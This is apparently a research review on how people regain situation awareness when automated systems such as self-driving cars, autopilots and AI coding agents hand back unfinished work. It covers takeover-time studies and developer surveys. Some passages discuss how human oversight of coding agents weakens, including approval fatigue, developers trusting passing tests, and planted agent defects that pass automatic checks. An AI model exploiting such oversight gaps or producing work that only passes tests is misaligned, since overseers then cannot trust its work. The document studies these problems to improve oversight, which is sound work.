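# Situation awareness when people take over unfinished work from automated systems

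## What a handback is and how understanding is measured

A handback is the moment an automated system returns an unfinished task to a person. It is one kind of handover, which is any transfer of an ongoing task between workers, human or machine. Handbacks happen in cars, aircraft and control rooms, and more recently in software development, where AI systems edit code for developers. They interest safety researchers because the person who receives the task has often not followed it closely and must learn its current state before they can act sensibly.

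A car is steering and braking by itself on a motorway while its driver reads messages. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings that the car's cameras depend on, so the car sounds a chime and displays an instruction to steer. This signal is called a takeover request, and the driver resuming the task is called a takeover. The time budget is the time from the request until the system can no longer cope, which here is when the car reaches the end of the markings. The takeover time is the time from the request until the driver first intervenes, for example by turning the wheel.

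A coding agent is an AI system that plans changes to a program, edits the files and runs tests without step-by-step instruction. Suppose a developer tells one to change how a booking program stores dates, and after half an hour it stops with three files edited and one test failing. Its partial work is everything it has done so far, including changes the developer would not see by opening those files, such as installing a newer version of a library. The work history is the record of what the agent tried, observed and changed. The agent may also leave a handover report, an account of the task's state, history and next steps. The reconstruction cost is the time and effort a successor, here the developer, spends finding out what the predecessor already knew but did not pass on.

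### Three levels of situation awareness

The driver and the developer both need situation awareness. The standard account is a three-level model, which Endsley set out for aviation in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society. A person perceives the elements of the situation at level 1, comprehends what those elements mean for the goal at level 2, and projects what will happen next at level 3.

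| Level | The car | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The lane markings stop ahead and a lorry is in the next lane. | Three files have changed and one test fails. |
| 2. Comprehension | The lorry blocks the only open lane. | The test fails because one module still expects the old date format. |
| 3. Projection | The lorry will still be alongside when the road narrows. | Updating that module will make existing bookings unreadable unless someone converts them. |

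The same levels apply to what one worker tells another. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a locked door. A report that mentions only the lock covers only perception. The recipient also needs to know that the door blocks the current goal and that a particular key will soon be needed.

Some critics of the model object that perceiving, understanding and anticipating overlap in practice. Others attribute awareness to the whole system of people, tools and displays instead of to one person. Separating the three is still useful for handbacks, because a developer who has not noticed the failing test needs different help from one who has noticed it and misread the cause.

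### Levels of automation and the stages of a handback

A person's awareness at the handback depends partly on what they were doing beforehand. Endsley divides a task into four roles (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and defines ten levels of automation by who fills each role. At level 1, manual control, the person fills all four. At level 5, decision support, the person and computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer implements it. At level 9, supervisory control, the person shares the monitoring and the computer does the rest. A coding agent that plans and edits unattended is closest to level 9. At level 10, the computer fills all four roles.

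Driving research uses a different scale, from the engineering standards body SAE International. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes level 2 systems as requiring the driver to watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately, while level 3 and level 4 systems let the driver do something else until a takeover request comes. The two scales classify different things, but both distinguish people who still take part from those who only wait. People who resume a task after automation has been doing it tend to respond more slowly or less well, which researchers call out-of-the-loop performance.

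A handback has five stages. During the *automated work*, the system acts and the person may or may not watch. The *signal* comes next, followed by the person's *first action*. *Rebuilt understanding* is when the person again grasps the situation well enough to plan. *Continuation* is the work that follows, including the choice to build on what the system did, discard it or return the task to the system.

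The signal stage is sometimes missing because people take over on their own initiative. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. The same proportion wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

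Action and understanding can come in either order when a person takes over. Zhang and colleagues describe several steps between the signal and the first action: the driver perceives the request, processes it, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. A driver can complete all of these and still not know what the car behind is doing, whereas a developer may read for an hour before changing a file.

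### Where the state of the task lies

The order differs because the two tasks differ. A driver who looks up can see most of the current state, such as the lorry, the barriers and the bend, and little of what the car did ten minutes ago matters now. What the driver lacks is time. Zhang and colleagues report that in 25 driving studies collected by an earlier review, time budgets ranged from 0 to 30 seconds and averaged 6.4 seconds.

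When the unfinished work is code or another document, its state is in the files and their history, and the screen shows only a small part of it. But a repository (the folder of files that make up a program, with the record of their versions) normally doesn't change while a developer reads it, so the developer usually has hours or days to understand it and is limited by how much effort they are willing to make.

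Aircraft move fast and hold part of their state in software, and Endsley's account of the 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, shows how this can mislead a crew. The crew of a Boeing 757 wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. They entered R in the flight management computer, whose database used that letter for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and then spent several minutes working out what had happened. They turned back towards the right course but kept descending in the meantime. Endsley notes that they knew their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close the terrain was, which is a Failure of comprehension rather than perception. The cockpit display drew the lateral path clearly but did not show the terrain below it.

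### What each measure captures and misses

Takeover time is the most frequent measure in driving research. Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies that report it, almost all from simulators that log the brake pedal and the steering wheel. It measures how quickly a person responds but doesn't show whether the person understood the road. It also depends heavily on the situation. Reported mean takeover times range from 0.87 seconds, when participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when the request started a 60-second countdown. Drivers who had a minute to respond had little reason to hurry, so a long takeover time may reflect choice rather than inability. The starting point can also be uncertain when the hazard and the request appear at different moments. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 publications for this reason, because nobody could tell which of the two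 the drivers had responded to.

Freeze-and-ask tests measure understanding directly. In the best known, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a researcher stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks the participant about all three levels: what is around them, what it means, and what will happen next. Experts with full knowledge of the situation supply the correct answers. The meta-review *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT detected a theoretically expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. This is good evidence, though these percentages measure agreement with what researchers already expected. Evidence on reliability is thin. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of the questions ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.70 is a common minimum.

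Freezing is also impractical outside a simulator, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes for real road traffic. Real-time probes avoid this problem by questioning people while they work with their displays in view. The most popular of these probes detected expected differences in only 64% of cases, and its scores partly track workload. Work on code is easy to stop, but the questions are hard to choose because a developer who cannot recall a function's name may know exactly where to find it. A pure memory test could therefore understate what that developer understands. Comprehension tests on code are a separate line of research. For example, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compares how well people understand code they produced with generative AI and code they wrote themselves.

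Resumption lag, a measure from the study of interruptions, is the time between returning to an interrupted task and the first useful action on it. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, had 96 students play a game of allocating fuel and munitions to tanks, and repeatedly interrupted them with 30 to 45 seconds of classifying objects on a simulated radar. The first mouse click after an interruption took 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. One weakness is that any click counted, useful or not. Recovery also continues after the first click. In *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, which covered 375 students and 13,377 interruptions, Altmann and Trafton (2007) found that response times kept falling for about ten responses, or roughly 15 seconds.

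Their explanation is that each remembered piece of the task makes the next one easier to retrieve. In their model the time for the response in position *p* is

RT(*p*) = *F* · exp(−*A*(*p*)), with *A*(*p*) = *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵖ⁻¹

where *F* sets the overall scale and *a*, a number below 1, is the strength of the link between neighbouring pieces. For the first response *A* is zero and nothing helps. With the average values from the second block of play (*F* = 3.97 seconds, *a* = 0.504), the formula gives about 4.0 seconds for the first response and 2.4 for the second, and levels off near 1.4.

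These experiments only partly resemble a handback. The students returned to a game exactly as they had left it, so they only had to recover an understanding they once had. In a handback, the automation has advanced the task, so the person must also learn some things they never knew. A better measure for handbacks is how much work it takes to reconstruct the state of the task. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) estimates this by counting the actions and tool results a successor goes through after taking over an interrupted coding task, though all the successors in the study were AI agents.

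Another approach is to plant a fault and see who finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a less obvious requirement but still passed the automatic checks. Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved. Resolving one is strong evidence that the person engaged with the substance of the work. However, the resolution rate depends on the fault as much as on the person. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so a percentage from a single experiment does not generalise far.

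Employers and passengers care about final task quality, but it is a poor guide to awareness because it mixes the predecessor's contribution with the successor's. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent at 181 points, and at 61 of them the repository already passed the official tests. A successor taking over at one of those 61 points could succeed without changing anything. Tests can also be too weak, as Dissanayake and colleagues designed the silent defects in their experiment to show.

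The remaining method is to ask people to rate their own understanding. These ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task. But according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies find no significant correlation between the most popular rating scale and the results of probe questions. The ratings seem to follow confidence and workload, and people who did well may rate their awareness higher regardless of how aware they were. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise found that in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, so people may be better at reporting how hard they looked than whether they were right.

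### State, history and reasons

None of these measures specifies what the person failed to understand. Three things may be hidden from the person at a handback. The *current state* is what is true of the task now, such as the speed of the lorry or the version of the installed library. The *history* is how the task reached that state, including what the system tried, what it observed and which attempts failed. The *reasons* are why the system made one change and not another.

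Endsley lists questions that pilots ask about their automation, including "What is it doing now?", which is about state, and "Why is it doing that?", which is about reasons. A developer who takes over half-finished code also has to ask about the past. KC and Budathoki point out that a successor who has only the files cannot tell what the predecessor tested, what failed or why a file changed. The files contain most of the state but almost none of the history, and they contain the reasons only where someone wrote them down.

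A fuller record helps more with what happened than with why. Bishop and colleagues observe that system logs are precise and timestamped but cover only what someone has set them up to record, so they omit intent. Human accounts include intent and strategy, but people leave things out and misremember. The developer in the earlier example might learn from a complete log that the agent deleted a check on booking dates at 10:14 and ran the tests again at 10:15. But the log might not show whether the agent removed the check as a temporary workaround or because the new date format made it unnecessary, and the developer has to know which before deciding whether to put it back.

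## How people lose track while the system works

Most people who take over work from an automated system were present while it ran, in the driver's seat or at the desk, but still have to work out what is going on. For example, a developer may be unable to tell why an agent removed a date check, even though they could have watched the agent remove it. Researchers have tried to explain why this happens since at least 1983, when Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*.

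*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises Bainbridge's central irony, which is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Part of the problem starts with how engineers divide the work. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes systems in which designers automate as many tasks as the technology allows and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's duties are then fragmented and hard to train for, and they usually include watching the automation and rescuing the process when it fails.

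The developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* repeats another of Bainbridge's points, that as failures become rarer, people get less practice at catching the ones that remain. More reliable automation should therefore lead to fewer handbacks, but people may handle each one worse.

Endsley separates out-of-the-loop performance into loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. She traces the loss of awareness to poor vigilance and complacency, to changes in feedback, and to a shift from active to passive processing. These causes call for different remedies, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

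### Vigilance and complacency

In a vigilance failure, a person misses a critical event after watching for a long time. Kaber and Endsley's example is an operator waiting for the pointer on a temperature gauge to move past a limit. The operator has little to do but a lot to look at, because every function that moves to the computer leaves indicators that someone must check. This work is tiring as well as dull, and Endsley cites research by Warm and colleagues in which people reported a high workload while monitoring.

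Complacency is excessive trust in automation, and Kaber and Endsley associate it with systems that rarely fail. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats (the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed) in the wrong position. The crew relied on an automatic warning to alert them and did not check the settings themselves. The warning did not work, and only one person on board survived. Complacency differs from the lapses in attention that follow hours of watching a gauge. A shorter shift would not have helped this crew, but a habit of checking the flaps by hand might have.

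It is hard to say how much trust is too much. If a warning has worked on every previous flight, relying on it gives the crew more time for other tasks. Endsley lists complacency among the problems in the Cali accident, but also notes that the pilots were busy with other tasks while the aircraft went off course. A crew in that position may trust the automation too much or have too much to do, and an outside observer will struggle to tell which.

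### From doing to watching

Kaber and Endsley use the term *passive information processor* for a person who observes another controller's decisions and agrees or disagrees with them. This person can scan the same displays as someone who controls the process directly, but doesn't have to plan, choose a response or carry it out. The proposed explanation for the loss of awareness is that people come to understand a situation largely by planning and choosing within it.

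A developer who changes the booking program's date format by hand must find every module that reads dates and work out what each one does with them. If an agent makes the change instead, the developer sees the modules' names go past but can follow along without asking why each one had to change.

Endsley and Kiris tested this idea in 1995. They gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that uses stored expert knowledge to recommend or make decisions. They compared five levels of control, from participants deciding alone to full automation. At the three levels in between, the expert system advised the participant, acted once the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant vetoed its decision. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much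 control participants had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

The loss of situation awareness was mainly in comprehension. Participants could still report the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant for their goal. People who had stopped paying attention would probably have missed the facts as well, which suggests that reduced vigilance was not the cause. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

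That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control people had and observed both their awareness and their decision time. Participants who had been making decisions until the failure also had more recent practice, which could have made them faster regardless of how well they understood the situation.

### Changed feedback

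Automation also changes what people can sense about the task. Endsley describes pilots moving from "doing to programming", where they type instructions into a computer and read the results on a display. She lists a possible error in entering the descent of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have asked for 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. The two typed values look almost alike, but a pilot flying by hand would have had to push the aircraft into the steeper descent, with some chance of noticing the mistake.

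Endsley calls a related problem "false worlds". A flight management computer draws a clear line through whatever points the crew has entered, so a wrong or unsafe route looks as convincing as a correct one. The display shows what the crew typed but gives little indication of whether the route is safe. Pilots can compare the route with a paper chart, but mismatched names like the one that misled the crew near Cali made this slow and error-prone. Endsley expects crews under time pressure to ignore the chart and trust the more prominent display.

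Automation can also remove feedback by working well, as when an autopilot compensates for a failing engine and keeps the aircraft flying straight. More vigilance training would not solve problems like these, because even attentive people cannot notice information they don't receive.

### Loss of skill

Loss of skill develops more slowly than the other causes, which can act within minutes. It limits what a person can do even when they fully understand the situation. Kaber and Endsley note that operators who have been away from direct control may have forgotten the manual skills they need for recovery.

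For AI systems, the case rests on mixed evidence. Mitchell and colleagues gather studies that link sustained use to skill loss, weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have lower brain connectivity. They argue in a position paper that current agents damage people's ability to oversee them, but not all of their evidence is equally relevant to handbacks. Lower brain connectivity while someone uses a writing tool may only mean that the tool is doing some of the work. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the tool away and compare people's performance with their performance before they used it.

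Mitchell and colleagues also raise the problem of skills that people never acquire. A developer who learns a new programming language with an agent may lack the skills to continue when the agent stops. The same can happen to an experienced developer working slightly outside their expertise.

Some developers already try to protect their understanding and skills. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of respondents said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, quote a developer who periodically rewrites a risky function by hand "just to keep the map in my head". That developer seems to be trying to keep track of a particular program as much as to maintain a general skill, and the same exercise may well do both.

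### Which functions to leave with the person

Designers can automate different parts of a task separately, so they need to know which parts keep people involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared the ten levels of automation from Endsley's scale. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper appears to describe the same experiment.

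Thirty students played a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for boxes that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate all of them, so each player needed a strategy. Every student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and each time the student had to play manually for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times to ask SAGAT questions.

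Six of the levels show the main contrasts.

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

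While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing, where they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate options, as in Decision Support. Surprisingly, performance did not differ significantly between Rigid System, where the student selected the option, and Supervisory Control, where the computer selected it.

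Automating implementation helped while the system worked, but Endsley and Kaber found that taking people out of implementation harmed their recovery when the automation failed. In a 2000 talk, Endsley added that people who could queue tasks in advance were the slowest to recover, and described them as the most out of the loop.

A queue could plausibly have this effect because it separates a decision from its result. A student who has queued several eliminations is already thinking about later ones when the automation stops, and must then work out which of the earlier ones went through. Batch Processing appears to work this way. If it does, a level near the bottom of the scale produced some of the best routine performance and some of the worst recovery. A level's number would then be a poor predictor of how far out of the loop it puts someone.

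Students had higher situation awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the options. If people understand a situation by making decisions in it, taking a decision away should have reduced their understanding. The lower workload may have left them more attention for the screen. This explanation agrees with Endsley's broader view that people perform well when they are involved in a task and aware of it but not overloaded.

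The design also makes some causes unlikely. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill, and students who experience three failures in a trial have little reason to trust the automation completely. The slower recovery therefore probably came from passive processing or changed feedback. Complacency and skill loss could slow recovery further in a real workplace, although professionals would also have far more training than these students. The researchers also measured awareness and recovery in different trials, so they could not check whether a student who was unaware just before a failure was slow to recover from it.

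### The trade-off and its critics

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improves routine performance but harms performance after a failure. Designers therefore face a tradeoff between the two.

Based on studies in realistic nuclear control rooms, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the trade-off holds in complex workplaces. In a 2020 reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that those studies had not properly tested the trade-off.

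The disagreement is partly about who takes over. Professional control-room operators work in crews, follow written procedures, and have seen simulated failures before. Students in a laboratory usually work alone on a task they learned that day. If training and teamwork protect people, the laboratory results overstate the problem for professionals. But a study can also miss the trade-off because its failures are too mild or it has too few participants, and a designer reassured by such a result would automate too much. Neither group is a close match for most handbacks to drivers and software developers. Drivers seldom rehearse a takeover, and developers rarely have a procedure for one.

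Experts are also hard to surprise in a test. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) describes plans to repeat the comparison of levels of automation in a simulated MD-11 airliner. Private pilots would fly a recreation of the Cali accident, including the late change of runway, and answer SAGAT questions from a set of about 45. Airline pilots would take part in a second study with different scenarios, because they already knew what had happened at Cali. People who know which failure is coming will be ready for it, so they may recover better in a simulator than in service.

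Kaber's plans also show that a single aircraft has several levels of automation. Setting a speed, heading or altitude for the autopilot to hold resembles Batch Processing, and programming a flight plan resembles Decision Support. Under Supervisory Control the computer flies the whole plan and the pilot can step in to reprogram it. Pilots can switch between these levels during a flight, so their awareness when control returns to them may depend on what they were doing a few minutes earlier as well as on the mode in use at the time.

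### Why intermediate levels sometimes fail

Intermediate automation should help because the person still does some of the planning or acting, and so has a reason to follow the task, while the computer does enough of the work to prevent overload. Kaber and Endsley report some support for this. Students let the most boxes reach the centre under Manual Control, and intermediate levels of automation improved performance overall.

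But the box experiment also shows two ways of sharing work badly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest overload as a reason, and a person might well be slower when they have to think of options and also evaluate the computer's. Batch Processing, if it was one of the queued levels, works well until the automation stops, but by then the person has lost track of the work they handed over.

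Coding agents often use another intermediate arrangement, in which the agent proposes an action and waits for the developer to approve it. This is close to Rigid System, where the computer generates the options and the person selects one. The developer makes the final decision but can approve an action without following the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the proportion ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

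Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code were not significantly more careful when approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not review the requests they still received more closely, and for most combinations of activity and action they reported reviewing them less closely.

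Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, in which people who answer one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The survey is consistent with that description but does not establish it, because it did not record how many requests each developer received. It can also be sensible to approve a familiar, low-risk command without studying it.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) did report paying closer attention. For four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, they were less likely to approve without checking. These developers may simply be more careful. But a diff also gives them something specific to examine, unlike a bare request for permission. That difference could plausibly explain why some shared decisions keep people involved and others do not.

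### Developers supervising coding agents

Three studies from 2026 describe what developers do while an agent works. The researchers asked developers about their habits and experiences or watched them work. They did not test what any developer knew about the state of a task, so none of the studies measured situation awareness.

The largest study is the survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and about half used them daily. Most (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The most demanding were understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%) and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%). These correspond roughly to comprehension and perception, so developers find it hard work to maintain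 the awareness they would need at a handback.

Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is the survey's closest measure of awareness, but like other self-ratings, it misses the gaps that developers have not noticed.

Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.24), and the survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot establish cause. Divided attention may lead people to accept code they do not understand, but people who already struggle to understand the code may also find monitoring harder.

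Park and colleagues watched 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects with their usual agent. The developers thought aloud as they worked and afterwards drew diagrams of how they supervised the agent. Park and colleagues distinguish *monitoring*, or following the agent's reasoning and edits, from *waiting*, or leaving it to run. Several developers alternated between the two. One read the output for a while, did something else, then came back and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong. Another worked on other things or watched YouTube.

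A developer who is watching YouTube is not trying to watch the agent, so this does not look like a vigilance failure. Developers decide that it is more efficient to look at the result later, and for many tasks they may be right. Park and colleagues accordingly treat *review* as a separate stage that comes after the agent has finished. Developers plan to rebuild their understanding at the end instead of maintaining it throughout, which depends on the agent finishing. If it stops halfway, the developer has to review unfinished work that may not run.

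The 40-minute sessions probably understate how often developers wait, because people who are sharing their screen and describing their thoughts to a researcher have a reason to stay with the task. Park and colleagues also examined 102 Reddit threads, which leaned further towards review. In the 30 threads they coded first, they collected 366 excerpts about reviewing and 73 about monitoring. People may post about review because it annoys them more, so the counts do not measure how developers spend their time.

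Some developers in the threads deliberately try to stay involved. To follow what is happening, one reads the code and talks to the model while it works. Another still writes the difficult architectural parts by hand because this forces them to understand what the agent is building. Both choose active over passive processing, much as Endsley and Kiris would recommend, but Park and colleagues did not test whether these developers ended up knowing more.

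For the third study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. They found that much of the oversight happens before the agent starts, when developers configure what it may do and plan the work with it. Some developers took a shortcut at the end by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues note from the same interviews that some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. A developer who relies on both knows the agent's plan and whether the tests pass, but may know very little about what happened in between, which they would need to know if the agent stopped early.

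Some developers have given even the monitoring to other agents. One Reddit user in Park and colleagues' sample built a relay that passes messages between two agents, Claude and Codex. It freezes and alerts the developer "if anything weird happens". The alert is effectively a takeover request, and the developer then has to catch up on a conversation they were not reading.

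## How long drivers need to take control and to understand the road

A driver who has stopped watching the road may have only seconds to take over, and may need longer to understand what the surrounding traffic is doing than to start steering.

### From the signal to the first steering or braking

In a 2013 study, Gold and colleagues measured how long drivers took to start moving their gaze, look at the road, put their hands on the wheel and intervene. Some later researchers also timed the first look in a mirror or the start of a lane change.

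Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the driving position than to perceive and process the takeover signal, especially when their arms had far to move. Traffic seems to have little effect on how long drivers take to get physically ready. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and cite two in which this time barely changed between situations. They suggest that reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex than a decision.

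Traffic matters more when the driver has to choose between braking and steering. Liang and colleagues report that in a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took over after 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Holding a phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds. Drivers probably spent the extra second in heavy traffic looking for a gap in the next lane.

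The measured time ends at the driver's first intervention, which many researchers define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Others use the acceleration of the steering wheel, so two studies can report different times for the same movement. Liang and colleagues treat the 2-degree and 10% thresholds as signs of the first conscious input. These thresholds exclude a hand resting on the wheel, but they don't separate conscious steering from a swerve made in alarm, which also turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

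### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest was from the 60-second countdown mentioned earlier.

Zhang and colleagues analysed these times in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in time is due to the phone. But few studies had tested any one pair, so each comparison includes only 4 to 17 studies.

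Second, they correlated all 520 times with 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' average age and the type of alert. This uses far more data but mixes causes together. For example, drivers who received an audible alert averaged 2.80 seconds and those who did not averaged 2.33, probably because researchers who study more advanced automation tend to use alerts and also give drivers more time. Similarly, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering averaged 2.66 seconds, while those who only had to keep the car in its lane averaged 3.43, because researchers mostly tested the harder choice in emergencies.

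Third, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant and allows for lasting differences between studies. In this model an audible alert makes drivers faster, as it does within experiments. The model works on the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply:

takeover time = 2.15 s × exp(sum of the effects that apply)

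The 2.15 seconds applies to a driver who is doing a visual task with free hands, hears an alert, faces an urgent situation and has no other traffic to consider. Holding a device adds 0.231 to the logarithm of the time, and nearby traffic adds 0.182, so a driver with both would take about 2.15 × exp(0.413), or 3.25 seconds.

| Change in the situation | Average change within experiments | Change from the model's 2.15 s |
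|---|---|---|
| More time available or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with free hands, compared with no task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible alert, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibrating alert, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 s | −0.35 s when added to sound |
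| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | Not in the model |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |

The two columns agree on the direction of every effect but not always on its size. Part of the difference for handheld devices arises because the model multiplies effects. In the model, holding a device adds 26% to the takeover time, which is 0.56 seconds in an urgent situation and 0.89 seconds in a relaxed one, where drivers start from 3.43 seconds. The within-experiment figures for sound, vibration and traffic come from five or fewer studies each, so the model is probably the better guide for those.

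Handheld devices matter most for policy. Looking at a mounted screen delays a driver's takeover by a few tenths of a second, while holding a phone delays it by at least twice as much, because the driver must first put the phone down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. They also think manufacturers would gain more from training drivers than from designing new alerts. Drivers who have taken over once before do so about a second faster than those who have not, whereas a vibrating seat may be no faster than a chime.

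In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the participant's first. Because practice makes drivers faster, someone who has to take over for the first time in months is likely to be slower than the published averages suggest.

### Why drivers with more time take longer

It may seem odd that giving drivers more time makes them slower. Several experiments tested this directly, and Liang and colleagues list their results.

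| Experiment | Time budgets | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| Clark and Feng, 2017 | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| Shahini and colleagues, 2023 | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

Drivers used only a small part of the extra time. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, giving drivers 12 more seconds delayed their average response by one second, and most of that delay came from the first 4 of those seconds. Two of the five experiments showed no real slowing.

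Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing a driver's *ability* to respond quickly from their *motivation* to do so, as Summala did for ordinary braking in 2000. A driver with 15 seconds to take over can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. That driver has a longer measured response time but is better prepared than one who grabs the wheel after a second.

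Comparisons between age groups give some support to this view. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, so they would take over later if ability were the main limit. But Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in six studies that compared age groups, most of which had average ages several decades apart. This may be because older drivers are more cautious and respond promptly even when they have time to spare. They may also become less absorbed in other activities while the car drives itself.

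The way researchers record takeover times adds to the effect. If the car reaches an obstacle after 5 seconds, no recorded takeover time can be longer than that. Zhang and colleagues note that some participants never responded and that the reported averages leave them out. A short time budget therefore excludes the slowest people from the data, which lowers the average even if nobody responds faster.

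Car designers should be careful with average takeover times from both relaxed situations and emergencies. In relaxed situations, drivers partly choose how long to take, so the average overstates how long they need. Averages from emergencies are closer to the limit of drivers' ability, but they omit some of the drivers who failed.

### How many drivers would miss a seven-second budget

The slowest drivers are the most at risk, and it is hard to tell from an average how long they take. The spread between drivers in one experiment is a better starting point than the spread of the 520 study averages, which reflects differences between experiments rather than between people.

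The experiment by Körber and colleagues used a time budget of 7 seconds. The older drivers in heavy traffic, with no other task, had a mean takeover time (*m*) of 3.41 seconds and a standard deviation (*s*) of 1.39 seconds. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most are fairly short and a few are very long. A log-normal distribution has this shape, and two formulas fit it to the mean and standard deviation:

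σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = 0.154, so σ = 0.392

μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2 = 1.150

The share of drivers who take longer than 7 seconds is then

1 − Φ((ln 7 − μ)/σ) = 1 − Φ(2.03) ≈ 2.1%

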